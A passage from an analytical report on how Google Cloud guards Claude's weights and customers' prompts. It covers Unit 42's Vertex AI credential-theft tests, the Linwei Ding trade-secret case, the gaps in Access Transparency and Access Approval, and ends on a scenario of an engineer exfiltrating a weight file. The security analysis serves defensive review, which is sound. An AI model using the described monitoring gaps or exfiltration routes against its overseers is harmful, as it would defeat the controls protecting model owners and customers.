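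In its test, Unit 42 uploaded a harmless model as the victim, replaced it as the attacker, and then deployed the replacement as the victim would. The replacement ran inside Google's serving infrastructure and sent out the credentials of an account in the tenant project. With these, Unit 42 could read model files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. It could also list the names of the victim's database tables, see who had access to them, and read logs describing Google's clusters.

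The researchers reported the flaw to Google on March 5, 2026, and within five days Google had given the report its highest priority and severity. A first fix on March 31 made the storage name unpredictable. A second on April 15 made the kit check who owns the storage, completing the repair 41 days after the report. The Hacker News (2026) wrote in June that Unit 42 said it had seen no real attacks. Customers had to install the new version themselves, so some may have stayed exposed longer.

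The account that Unit 42 captured in 2026 has the same name, "custom-online-prediction", as the one it used in 2024. Both times, the account could read other deployments' files. Google's earlier fix must have closed some route or removed some permission, but it evidently didn't limit each deployment to its own model. A deployed model needs only its own weights, and both attacks would have been much less harmful if the account had been able to read nothing else.

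VPN Central's *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Could Let Attackers Hijack Machine Learning Model* describes an earlier flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for comparing training runs, that also involved predictable storage names. Google warned in a bulletin that the flaw could let one customer run code in another's environment and steal models. Google fixed it in version 1.133.0 of the kit, but versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 still had the same mistake in the code for uploading models.

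### Default permissions for agents

In a separate 2026 study, *Double Agents*, Unit 42 examined Agent Engine, the part of the platform that runs customers' agents. The team deployed an agent that revealed the credentials of its service agent, an account that could by default read every file in the customer's cloud storage. The account could also read deployment files in the tenant project and download private Google container images containing the core of the Agent Engine software. The researchers could not access one restricted storage area mentioned in the deployment files.

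Google changed how it deploys agents and rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses. It also advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has fewer permissions. When the security company XM Cyber reported two other ways for a user with few rights to take over a powerful service agent on Vertex AI, Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

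Unit 42 asked Google whether an attacker could use the captured account to tamper with the images that other customers run. Google replied that strong controls prevent the account from altering them. This protection is important for software because a tampered image could spread to thousands of customers, but it doesn't keep a model secret, since anyone who can read the model's file can copy it. Customers' code could reach an account that Google had allowed to read some of its own private software, so a partner's files could in principle be exposed in the same way.

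Palo Alto Networks sells products against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in alarming findings. But Google accepted and fixed the two flaws from 2024 and the one in the software kit. All the tests concerned models or agents that customers upload, tune or build, and none reached Claude's weights or another customer's tenant project. An attacker would have much less to work with against Google-managed Claude, where customers can't run code next to the model. The tests show that Google has more than once given accounts on this platform wider access than they needed, and that outsiders noticed before Google did. Only Google, and perhaps Anthropic, can check whether the accounts that can read Claude's weights have been set up more carefully.

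### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding didn't have to get past most of these controls. Google hired him in 2019 to write software that helps GPUs run AI programs efficiently in its data centres, for Google and its cloud customers. His job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the chips, the software that manages them and the models they support.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding uploaded such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. He copied their contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In February 2025, the department raised its count of the files from more than 500 to more than 1,000.

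The documents described Google's TPUs and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a network card that Google had designed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* doesn't list any model's weights among the contents. While employed at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, and he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

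Google logged file transfers throughout and compared where employees logged in with the doors they opened with their badges. It noticed when Ding uploaded more files on December 2, 2023, and an investigator questioned him within a week. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything but didn't mention the earlier uploads. Google found those only after December 29, more than 19 months after the first one. Its security staff received a tip that day about his business in Beijing, as The Wire China reports, and then went back through the records of his network activity.

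The logs contained the evidence, but nobody had recognised it. Even after catching Ding once, Google seems to have taken his word without searching the previous year's records. Security footage also showed investigators that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China. The indictment doesn't accuse this colleague of knowing about the theft, and scanning the badge may have looked like a small favour. Requiring a second person's approval depends on colleagues refusing such favours.

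In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

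Each of those convictions carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A sentence of under a year probably won't deter someone if a rival company or a foreign government has offered them millions for a model.

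Ding's case does not show that he could have taken Claude's weights in the same way. He took documents that he was allowed to open on his laptop, as many employees need to do for their jobs. Hardly anyone needs the weights of a partner's model on a laptop, and Google can keep them on production machines, behind the approvals and checks that Ding never faced. The weights are also far larger. If his thousand files averaged a megabyte each, they came to one gigabyte, while a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, a thousand times as much. That is too much to paste into a note-taking program, and uploading it from an employee's laptop should be much easier to spot.

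Ding's documents would still help someone planning to steal weights, because they explain how Google's software assigns work to the machines that run large models. The case also weakens any argument that relies on Google detecting a theft through its logs. Google needed a tip to find uploads that had gone on for almost a year, and a thief who had copied Claude's weights would need only one successful transfer.

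## How Access Transparency and Access Approval work

Google's logs contained the evidence against Linwei Ding, but only Google's staff could read them. Google Cloud offers customers two tools for overseeing Google employees' access to their content. Access Transparency gives a customer a log entry when an employee accesses its content, and Access Approval requires the employee to get the customer's approval first. Both work best for files that a customer stores with Google. It is less clear how well they work for prompts sent to Claude.

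### From a support case to a log entry

Suppose the hospital keeps its patient summaries in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, and some files come back garbled. An administrator opens a support case. According to Google Cloud (2025), frontline support staff see only less sensitive details, such as the name of the bucket holding the files, so the first person to work on the case probably won't read any summaries. If those details aren't enough, an engineer may need to look inside a file.

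Google's staff have no access to customers' data by default. An engineer who needs access for a support case must be on the right access list, use a trusted device and log in with a physical security key. The engineer then enters the case number in an internal tool as the reason for access, and the tool checks it against the engineer's role and the circumstances. Google Cloud says the case must also be open and directly linked to the engineer.

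A colleague may also have to approve the access. Google's 2025 paper is inconsistent about this, since it first rules out any access to customer data without another person's approval but later describes that approval as necessary only if the tool requires it.

When the engineer gets in, Access Transparency writes an entry to the hospital's logs. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* gives a sample entry and explains its fields. The most useful ones are these:

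| Field | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|
| Job title | The employee's type of job, such as "Engineering", but no name |
| Employing entity | The company that employs them, such as Google LLC |
| Office country and physical location | Where they have a permanent desk, and where they were at the time |
| Product and resource name | The service, and the particular file, database or machine |
| Method | The type of action, such as "GoogleInternal.Read" or "GoogleInternal.Delete" |
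| Permission type | Whether their permission covered only settings and logs or could also include customer data |
| Reason | A reason code, sometimes with a case number |
| Event ID | A label shared by every access made for the same reason, such as one support case |

The employee in the sample works for Google LLC, is based in the United States and was in Canada at the time of the access. The employee accessed one file in Cloud Storage because of a support case. The hospital could look up that case and check that the file was related to it. If the case was about garbled summaries and the employee had opened a payroll file, the hospital could ask Google why.

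In an entry, the permission type "DATA_READ" means that the employee could have read customer data, but not necessarily that they did. Even "GoogleInternal.Read" may mean only that someone looked at the permissions on a file. Because entries contain no names, only Google, not the hospital, can tell whether five accesses for five different reasons were made by five employees or by one who kept inventing reasons.

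### Five reasons for access

Each entry gives one of five reason codes.

| Code | When Google's staff use it |
|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | The customer asked for help |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google is investigating or repairing a suspected fault, or its account managers are offering help unasked |
| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | Google is responding to an outage or an alarm in its systems |
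| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google is looking into security, fraud, abuse or compliance |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google is answering a legal demand |

If Google cites a support case, the hospital can check this properly against its own record of the case. If Google cites an outage, the hospital can compare this with any outage that it noticed or that Google announced. Google doesn't share the numbers of its internal tickets, so when it cites a fault it was investigating, the hospital has to take its word that there was one.

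The log is therefore most informative when the hospital started the process. A sensible administrator would set up an alert for every entry with a different reason code and treat the rest as routine once someone had matched the case numbers. Google's logging tools allow such alerts, and customers can also send the entries to their existing security software.

### Who gets the logs, and how soon

Access Transparency is now on by default for every Google Cloud organisation, the top-level account that a company or public body uses to group its projects. The change is fairly recent. Customers once had to qualify for the service and switch it on, and a security guide from the software company Cloudaware still lists it as off by default. Google Cloud's *Enabling Access Transparency*, last updated in October 2026, now explains only how to confirm that the service is running.

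According to Google Cloud, a project has to belong to an organisation to get log entries, so a doctor who tried Claude in a personal project might get none. Hospital staff can read the entries only if an administrator has given them the Private Logs Viewer role, so a customer may well have the logs and never look at them.

Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls* describes the logs as "near real-time" but gives no maximum delay. In the sample entry, which is only an illustration from 2017, about 13 seconds pass between the entry's timestamp and its arrival in the logging system. The exact delay hardly matters for most purposes. An employee can read or photograph a page of patient notes in a minute, so even a prompt entry would reach the hospital too late to prevent the access, which is the purpose of Access Approval.

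### Asking the customer first

Access Approval has three modes. In the default mode, "Transparency", the hospital can see what Google's staff have done but can't refuse them access. Google Cloud's *AccessApprovalSettings*, a reference for programmers, describes this mode as audit-only, with every access "pre-approved instantly". In the second mode, "Streamlined support", Google automatically approves access for staff working on the customer's own support cases and asks the customer to approve any other access. The third mode, also called "Access Approval", requires approval for every access that the service covers.

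An administrator who configures Access Approval through the API should set the mode explicitly, because Google's documentation gives conflicting defaults. The API reference says that all access requests need the customer's approval if nobody has set a policy, while the console guide says that customers start in audit-only mode. A customer who relied on the wrong page could believe they were able to block access when they weren't.

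If the hospital has chosen the third mode, the engineer must send a request before opening the garbled file. Google emails the hospital's approvers, at up to 50 addresses, or sends a message to the hospital's own software through Pub/Sub, Google's messaging service. According to Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request*, the approver sees what the engineer wants to access, the reason and case number, the countries where the engineer works and is currently located, and when the access would end. In Google's sample, access would end five days after the request.

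The approver should check the first item carefully because, by default, Google's staff request access to a whole project, and approval covers everything in it. An engineer investigating a fault in one file could therefore get access to every summary in the hospital's project. The hospital can tell Google to request access to individual resources where possible, but it will then receive more requests and may wait longer for help.

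If the approver agrees, Access Approval signs the request with a cryptographic key, and Google uses the signature to check that nobody has altered the request. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* explains that Google manages this key by default. The hospital can instead create its own key in Cloud KMS, Google's key management service, or keep one outside Google. An external key gives the hospital better evidence of what it approved, because anyone who controls the key can produce a valid approval that the hospital never gave. The hospital also has its own record of each time Google asked to use the external key.

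Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests* says that any Google employee who matches the approved reason and locations, not just one named engineer, can use an approval until it expires. The approval gives them no new permissions, so they still have to pass Google's internal checks. The approver can choose a different expiry date for each request. Google recommends 30 days as the default, which is a long time to leave a project open for a garbled file. The hospital can revoke the approval early, and access also ends when the support case closes, which is a good reason to close cases promptly.

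### If nobody answers

The engineer can't open the file if the hospital ignores or dismisses the request. Google dismisses an ignored request after 14 days or when it expires, whichever comes first, and the engineer then has to send a new one. Google recommends dismissing an unwanted request rather than ignoring it, because this prompts the engineer to follow up.

If a customer doesn't answer an access request, Google's staff can't reach the data, so the fault goes unrepaired. Google Cloud warns that Access Approval may slow its support dramatically. Its guarantees of service quality don't cover a disruption to the extent that the customer's use of Access Approval affected it. Google advises against the feature for projects that need high availability and a rapid response from support. A hospital that uses Claude in its emergency department would have to choose between the power to refuse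 access and faster repairs, or make sure somebody could answer requests at any hour.

Streamlined support is a reasonable compromise for many customers. The hospital has already asked for help in those cases, and the log records what Google's staff did with the access. The hospital can still refuse accesses it didn't ask for, which it can't check well from the log.

### Emergencies and legal demands

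Google can override the veto in an emergency. According to the overview of administrative access, it can do so only for urgent threats to its own services and infrastructure or to customers' services and content. Access Approval then marks the request "auto-approved", and the hospital finds it in its history afterwards, along with the usual Access Transparency entry. Google's 2025 paper says engineers still have to be on the resource's access list. Google used to make such accesses without any Access Approval record.

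Google has switched off automatic approval for Sovereign Controls by Partners and EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications, two products aimed at customers with strict rules about foreign access. Other customers have to trust Google's judgement of what counts as urgent.

Access for legal demands is also auto-approved, so if a court orders Google to hand over the hospital's files, the hospital can't block the access by refusing the request. Google's policy is to send the government to the customer first, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*. If that fails, only Google's legal team can create the justification staff need for access. The hospital should then see a log entry with the code for a third-party request.

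Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* makes an exception for orders that forbid Google to tell the customer. Google creates no log entry in that case, and the same exclusion applies to Access Approval. The hospital therefore can't tell from an empty log whether nobody has accessed its files or someone has and a court has forbidden Google to disclose it.

### Key Access Justifications

A related service, Key Access Justifications, controls the use of customer-managed keys that encrypt the customer's data. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* explains that each request to use such a key comes with a reason code. The customer sets a policy that allows some reasons and refuses others.

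For example, the hospital could keep its key outside Google with Thales or Fortanix, security companies that Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* lists as partners. When one of the hospital's own programs opens a patient summary, the key request includes the code for customer access, and the key manager allows it. When a Google engineer tries to open the summary for a support case, the request includes a different code. If the hospital's policy refuses that code, the engineer gets only the encrypted file.

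This is a stronger barrier than a log or a request for approval, because it doesn't rely on every tool inside Google to stop the engineer. Key Access Justifications also covers requests for the key from Google's automated systems, whereas Access Transparency covers only people. When Google introduced the combination of Key Access Justifications and external keys, it told customers that Google could not decrypt their stored data without their approval.

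But Google's systems write the reason codes. If a faulty or malicious program labelled an engineer's request as one from the hospital, the key manager could not detect the false label. The hospital has to rely on Google's promise to protect the integrity of the justifications. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* also includes a code for requests whose reason is missing, perhaps because of a bug. The hospital would have to decide in advance whether to refuse these requests, which could lock out its own programs, or allow them, which could let through access it would otherwise refuse.

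The service also protects only stored data, not a summary that Claude is reading in a server's memory. It doesn't protect the logged prompts from Fable and Mythos either, which the customer's key doesn't cover.

### What Google covers on Agent Platform

Google Cloud's *Supported services* page for Access Transparency lists more than a hundred services. Most have no caveats, including Cloud Storage. Agent Platform is on the list as generally available, but with a note that access by Google's staff to data there "isn't always logged". Google publishes separate lists of the platform's covered and excluded parts, which have changed over time:

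| Part of the platform | Access Transparency |
|---|---|
| Generative AI on Vertex AI | Covered |
| Training, pipelines and most other machine-learning tools | Covered |
| Agent Engine | Excluded in September 2025, covered by June 2026 |
| Vector Search, which finds similar items in large collections | Covered, except version 2.0 |
| Custom containers that serve a customer's own trained models | Excluded |
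| Explainable AI with custom containers | Excluded |
| AutoML forecasting data and models | Excluded |
| Tuning and running image models | Excluded in September 2025 |
| RAG Engine, which finds documents for a model to use in its answers | Excluded in September 2025 |

The older details come from Google Cloud's *Access Transparency in Vertex AI*. In September 2025, that document had one tool, Vizier, on both lists, so customers can't settle every question by reading them. Google also adds services often. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency release notes* record a July 22, 2026 preview of the logs for Agent Identity, a service that gives AI agents their own identities. The logs were generally available by September.

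The exclusion for custom containers could matter to the hospital if it trained its own model to read X-rays and packaged it with its own serving software. A Google engineer could then look at the images sent to that model without creating a log entry. Google doesn't explain the exclusion. A likely reason is that its tools can locate customer data in Google's own software but not in a container someone else built.

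Access Approval has the same gaps. Google Cloud's *Supported services* page for it lists Vertex AI as generally available and refers to the limits on Access Transparency. An organisation can enrol services one at a time, but a single project or folder must enrol all of them or none.

### Partner models

The lists of covered and excluded parts don't name partner models, but "Generative AI on Vertex AI" seems to include them. Google Cloud's separate table of security controls for generative AI features supports this reading because it has a row for partner models. The table also has a column for Access Transparency, so a hospital that needs to know whether Claude is covered should check the entry for partner models and ask Google to confirm it in writing. Google Cloud ticks Access Transparency for Agent Platform in its table of machine-learning controls, but this doesn't show that Claude is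 covered, because parts of the platform are excluded.

Google Cloud applies Access Transparency to its logs of Fable and Mythos prompts, so the hospital should get an entry if a Google employee reads one of its flagged prompts. The entry's code would presumably be GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW.

Google doesn't mention Access Approval for these logs. If it did apply, a customer using Claude to plan a cyberattack could block the investigation, which Google is unlikely to have intended. The hospital should assume that it can see these reviews but can't stop them. It would be better placed under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards if it stored the prompts in its own Cloud Storage bucket, because Access Transparency and Access Approval both cover Cloud Storage with no noted limits.

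Prompts from ordinary use of Opus, Sonnet or Haiku aren't logged, but they still pass through the memory of the servers that run Claude. If one of these servers crashes and an engineer examines a copy of its memory containing prompts from twenty customers, it isn't clear whether all twenty should get an Access Transparency log entry.

Google excludes access that "doesn't target Customer Data", such as when an employee calculates the average size of records in a database shared by many customers. An engineer debugging the serving software could say that the prompts weren't the target either. An older paper, Google Cloud (2020), describes the logs as covering "manual targeted accesses". But Google's overview of administrative access includes anything that "can grant a human access to user content", which a copy of the server's memory does. This broader definition is fairer to customers, but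 Google hasn't said which definition its systems follow.

### Small gaps in ordinary use

Google doesn't create Access Transparency entries when its staff see the names of projects, buckets, virtual machines and similar resources. Since frontline support staff often need only these names, much of their routine work may not show up in the log. This is harmless when the names are generic, but a bucket that the hospital named after a patient or an unannounced drug trial could reveal confidential information without leaving an entry.

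BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large amounts of data, has a similar gap. Support staff can view the text of a customer's queries, and this may not create a log entry. A query that searches for a patient by name contains the name, so the hospital's analysts would do better to search by patient number.

The hospital can also accidentally exempt a Google consultant from Access Transparency and Access Approval by giving the consultant a normal account in its project. Google then treats the consultant like any other user. The consultant's actions appear in Cloud Audit Logs, the hospital's record of its own users' actions, if the hospital has turned on the relevant logging.

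### Access by software

Access Transparency records what Google's personnel do, but programs account for most access to data on Google's machines. Google leaves out access by its standard automated systems if the code has passed its internal review. It gives the example of a program that regularly computes a fingerprint of customers' files to check for damage. The exclusion is sensible up to a point, because logging every such check would make the few entries that matter hard to find.

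Access Transparency probably doesn't log the automated part of Claude's abuse monitoring. If the hospital sends 10,000 prompts to Fable in a month, automated tools may analyse every one of them, and the hospital's log would probably stay empty. If the tools flag three prompts and a Google employee reads them, the hospital should get entries for those three.

Google counts access as human even when somebody uses an automated route to give a person indirect access to the content. Under this rule, if an engineer wrote a script to email patient summaries to a colleague, that would count as human access. The hospital would get a log entry only if Google's systems detected it. According to the 2020 paper, customers can't see the internal logs that would show unreviewed code running on Google's servers, although a central security team monitors them.

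AI agents make the distinction between people and software harder to maintain. Google now uses AI agents in customer support and logs their access to customers' content. The log entries give the job title as "Support Agent" and show question marks instead of countries, because an AI agent has no office. Google evidently considers an AI system that reads a customer's files to solve a problem more like an employee than like a program that checks for damage. But Google's documentation mentions only support agents. If Google also uses AI agents to investigate crashes or look for abuse, it's unclear from the documentation whether they count as personnel or as standard automated systems.

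### Access by Anthropic

The log has a field that Google defines as the employer of "the Google personnel making the access". This field may sometimes contain another company's name, because Google uses outside firms for some of its customer support. But Anthropic's employees are not Google's personnel in any ordinary sense, and none of the reason codes describes a review by a model's developer.

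This matters most for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Google still tells customers that they must enable prompt sharing with Anthropic. If a Google program sent the hospital's prompts to Anthropic, the transfer would probably go unlogged under the exclusion for automated systems. If an Anthropic employee then read the prompts on Anthropic's own machines, Google's logging tools would not record it.

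The logs as Google describes them have no obvious place for a program's transfer of prompts to another company's staff. A customer could still argue that Google ought to log it, because Google justifies the exclusion for automated systems by saying that no human can view or export the content they handle, and such a program doesn't fit that description. But a hospital shouldn't count on winning that argument after the fact.

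Anthropic says the prompts stay in Google's environment. If so, automated tools may still analyse them there, but a customer would probably get no log entry for that, whichever company wrote the tools. Access Transparency covers only Google's staff, so in the Anthropic-managed service the hospital would need a record from Anthropic to learn which Anthropic staff had read its prompts.

### How far a customer can check the record

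When a hospital uses both services, most Google employees who have a legitimate reason to open its files will leave a log entry. An employee without a legitimate reason has to invent one, which the hospital might question. A customer that reads its own log provides a second check, and it knows better than Google which accesses make sense. With full Access Approval, it can also refuse access before anyone opens the file.

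Both services depend on Google's systems recognising an access. An engineer who uses the approved support tool triggers the check, the approval request and the log entry, but one with root access who reads a server's memory directly might trigger none of them unless Google has built the same reporting into that route. Signing approvals with the hospital's own key doesn't help in that case, because the engineer never asks for one. Copying Claude's weights is even further from what these services cover, because it needn't involve the hospital's data.

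Google says its internal auditors monitor staff access and independent auditors regularly examine its products. It describes these audits in general terms and doesn't point to one that tests whether customers' logs are complete. Such a test would start from Google's internal records of staff access, including access outside the usual tools, and check that each access that should have produced a log entry did. Google has paid NCC Group to examine other security systems and published the results, so it could commission and publish this test too.

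A customer can test this reporting. The hospital could put a damaged file in a bucket, open a support case that requires someone to look inside the file, and see whether an approval request and a log entry arrive. If either is missing, the hospital has found a serious fault. Receiving both shows that the reporting works for an engineer who follows the rules.

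## Whether Google says these protections cover a partner's weights

Google doesn't appear to have said publicly that its protections for customers' data also cover Claude's weights. Google's promises in its customer terms, data processing addendum and partner model documentation are about prompts, responses and stored files. When Google writes about weights, it usually means those of its own models, or of models that a customer has trained or runs itself. Some of the protections cover Claude's weights anyway, because they apply to everything on a machine.

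### What Google's contract counts as customer data

Most of Google's promises apply to "Customer Data". As of early 2026, Google Cloud's terms of service define this as data "provided to Google by Customer or End Users through the Services under the Account", plus whatever the customer or its users derive from that data by using the services. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, lists new restrictions on AI agents in its summary of the October 2026 revision, but no change to this definition.

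The hospital's patient notes fit the definition because the hospital sends them to Google through its own account. Claude's summaries also fit because the hospital derives them from the notes. Claude's weights don't fit because the hospital never had them and its prompts don't change them.

The weights could still be Anthropic's Customer Data, depending on how they reached Google. Anthropic rents computers from Google, so it is a customer as well as a supplier. If it uploads a weight file to a storage bucket in its own account, the file fits the definition. If it trains a model on rented TPUs, the weights also fit, because it derives them from data that it provided. These definitions come from Google's standard terms. Anthropic has committed to spend $121.3 billion, so it has surely negotiated its own terms, but it is unlikely to have accepted less protection than the standard ones give.

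The copy that answers the hospital's prompts, however, presumably comes from Anthropic under its hosting contract. Anthropic would be supplying it as a company whose product Google resells, not as a user of Google's services under an account. Even if Google's systems collected the file from Anthropic's own bucket, the definition doesn't settle whether Google's copy would still be Anthropic's Customer Data.

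Google's terms also have a wider category, Confidential Information, which includes anything one party discloses to the other in connection with the agreement, if the discloser marks it as confidential or people would normally consider it so. Weights are confidential by any normal standard. The hosting contract almost certainly has a similar clause, so Google probably owes Anthropic a general duty to keep the weights secret. Such clauses usually don't specify who may open a file or who receives a log.

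Google does not object in principle to treating weights as customer data. It already does so for the adapter weights that a customer gets by tuning a model, which the customer can encrypt with its own key and delete at any time (Kaganovich, Kanungo and Hanssen, 2024, *Google Cloud's Approach to Trust in Artificial Intelligence*).

With a common kind of adapter, this covers very little of the model. Suppose one grid of weights in the model, W, has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. The adapter changes the calculation from Wx to (W + AB)x, where A has 10,000 rows and 16 columns and B has 16 rows and 10,000 columns. A and B together hold 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as W. If the hospital tuned a model this way, the chips would hold both the original weights and the adapter's weights while answering its requests, but only the adapter's weights would be the hospital's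 Customer Data.

### What Anthropic would gain from the label

Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* sets out Google's obligations to the owner of Customer Data. If the served copy of Claude counted as Anthropic's Customer Data, Google could use it only to provide, secure and monitor its services, or as Anthropic instructed. That would rule out studying the weights to improve Gemini, which competes with Claude. Google could let its staff access the weights "only as strictly necessary" to follow Anthropic's instructions.

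Google would also have to notify Anthropic "promptly and without undue delay" after becoming aware of a "Data Incident". The addendum defines this as a breach of Google's security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of Customer Data, or to unauthorised access to it.

Google must delete Customer Data as soon as reasonably practicable after the customer tells it to, and within 180 days at most. The government's withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted 19 days. Even if Anthropic had told Google to delete the files on the first day, Google could have kept them until the model returned without exceeding the 180-day limit.

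Anthropic's right to check would be limited too. Under the addendum, Google has to allow a customer's own audit only if privacy law requires one, and it probably wouldn't for how Google guards a weight file. Otherwise, the customer reviews certificates and yearly reports from auditors whom Google appoints. Google Cloud tells users of partner models that its generative AI certifications still apply, but refers them to the model cards or the developers for details about the models themselves.

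### Where Google does mention weights

Google's clearest public statement about a partner's weights concerns self-deployed models, where Google Cloud tells customers that "you cannot export the weights". This restricts customers, and there is no equivalent statement about Google's staff. Google lists the restriction among practical considerations, next to a note about which type of endpoint works, so it looks more like a product limitation than a security commitment. A 2025 version of the list also warned that customers couldn't upload models to a project with VPC Service Controls, so a bank that used those controls as its data boundary apparently had to choose between them and a partner's model. The current list doesn't include this warning.

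*Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, by Curry and Beanish, covers Google's Secure AI Framework, a list of risks to AI systems and controls against them. One control is to minimise internal access to "models, weights, datasets" in storage and in use, and the risks it addresses include model theft. Read alone, this sounds like the promise to protect partners' weights that is missing from Google's other statements.

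But Curry and Beanish are explaining how Google Cloud's customers can apply the framework. They limit their paper to customers who use Google's own foundation models or create new models, and divide each control into what Google does and what the customer should consider. For access to weights, they list encryption in storage and in transit as Google's part, and permissions, VPC Service Controls, confidential computing, Access Transparency and Access Approval as the customer's. The weights therefore seem to belong to a customer that has trained or tuned a model. Curry and Beanish were aware of partner models, since they mention them elsewhere, for example when they explain how to log requests.

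Kaganovich and colleagues describe a control that protects Google's own models against insiders at Google. Google signs a record that ties each model to the account that trained it, and checks its models against the expected keys. This would catch an insider who changed a model's weights, but not one who copied them, because an exact copy still has a valid signature.

Google may check partners' files in a similar way. According to the training site Tutorials Dojo, it scans the checkpoints (saved weight files) of third-party partner models to make sure they are authentic. This protects customers from a tampered model but doesn't prevent theft of the weights. If Google scans Claude's files too, the scanner is one more program that can read them.

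Google has also promised to isolate model weights while they're in use on its TPU 8tx, but that product isn't available yet, and Google hasn't said it will run Claude on it.

### Seven controls, for prompts and for weights

In the table, "expressly claimed" means Google says the control protects customers' data on the platform. "Follows" means Google doesn't name the asset, but the control would have to cover it given how it works. "Not stated" means neither applies. The last column covers only the Google-managed service.

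| Control | Prompts and responses | Claude's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Expressly claimed | Follows |
| Customer-managed encryption keys | Expressly claimed for data the customer stores, but not for logged Fable and Mythos prompts | Not stated |
| VPC Service Controls | Expressly claimed | Not stated |
| Access Transparency | Expressly claimed, with gaps | Not stated |
| Access Approval | Expressly claimed for the platform, with the same gaps | Not stated |
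| Titan | Expressly claimed for users of Vertex AI | Follows, on machines that have the chip |
| Internal staff controls | Expressly claimed | Follows, but Google hasn't said how strict they are for Claude |

Of these protections, encryption at rest most clearly covers a partner's weights. Kaganovich and colleagues write that Google encrypts all data stored in Google Cloud, with the same key management systems it uses for its own data. A weight file stored there is data, so that statement covers it. Titan checks a server's firmware regardless of what the server will hold, and Curry and Beanish say that users of any Google Cloud service benefit from this.

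The four controls marked "not stated" are all tools that a customer applies to its own part of Google Cloud. The hospital can draw a boundary around its project and read a log of who opened its files, but Claude's weights are outside the project and aren't among those files. The hospital can't apply these tools to Anthropic's weights, so it's unsurprising that Google doesn't say whether the tools protect them.

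### The case that protection extends to the weights

The addendum's security appendix is broader than the promises in the main text. Google commits to controlling staff access to production servers through a central system and limiting it to a small number of authorised people. It also logs access to its systems. Google erases disks before they leave the premises, and at least two independent validators confirm that nothing is left. These measures apply regardless of whose data is on the server or disk.

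Google also promises to keep unauthorised people out of "systems used to process Customer Data". Claude's servers are such systems, since the hospital's prompts pass through them. If Google keeps an engineer off a server to protect those prompts, the engineer can't read the weights in its memory either. The promise may not cover the stored weight file, which could be in a storage system that never handles prompts.

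Kaganovich and colleagues make a broader claim, that layered security controls protect "AI models running on Google Cloud". Claude runs on Google Cloud, and they mention elsewhere that Google offers third-party models, so the claim, read literally, covers Claude. They don't say whom the controls protect the models from, and the surrounding passage is meant to reassure customers. The claim would be a weak basis for a legal argument, but it suggests that Google considers protecting models part of the platform's function.

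The case that customer protections cover a partner's weights is strongest for weights that Anthropic keeps in its own Google Cloud projects. Anthropic could use every customer tool in the table for them. It could encrypt the files with a key held outside Google, draw a boundary around the projects, read the Access Transparency logs and require its approval before Google's staff open anything. Curry and Beanish recommend VPC Service Controls for projects with "sensitive AI models", partly as a defence against malicious insiders. Customer protections fairly clearly cover these files as far as they cover any stored file, but they help much less once the weights are in a chip's memory.

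### The case against

In the Google-managed service, the logs go to the customer who sends the prompts. If a Google engineer opened a Claude weight file and Google's systems logged the access, it isn't clear where the entry would go. If the file is in a Google-owned project, the entry would presumably go to Google.

Anthropic may have negotiated better protections, such as its own feed of access records, a key that only it controls, or a right to inspect the servers. Claude sells well on the platform, which would have given Anthropic some bargaining power. Or it may have settled for a confidentiality clause and compensation if something went wrong. Outsiders can't tell which, because the hosting terms are private. The public terms are a poor guide because they were written for customers who buy computing from Google, not for companies that supply it with models.

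Google's silence is only weak evidence about its practice. Its documentation is for customers, few of whom care how Google guards Anthropic's property, and Google may not want to tell thieves much about it. Still, Google does write about the weights of customers' adapters and of its own models. It has not said that Access Transparency or customer-managed keys protect Claude's weights in the Google-managed service, so anyone who cites them as protection is going beyond what Google has claimed.

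The platform-wide controls very probably protect the weights, at least against outsiders and people who steal disks. The customer tools probably don't, unless the private contract gives Anthropic its own version of them.

### An engineer copies a weight file

Suppose a Google engineer who helps run Claude's servers can get temporary permission to read the weight file. The engineer requests it, citing a real fault, and a colleague approves. The engineer then copies the file to another storage location inside Google, and from there moves it out of the company.

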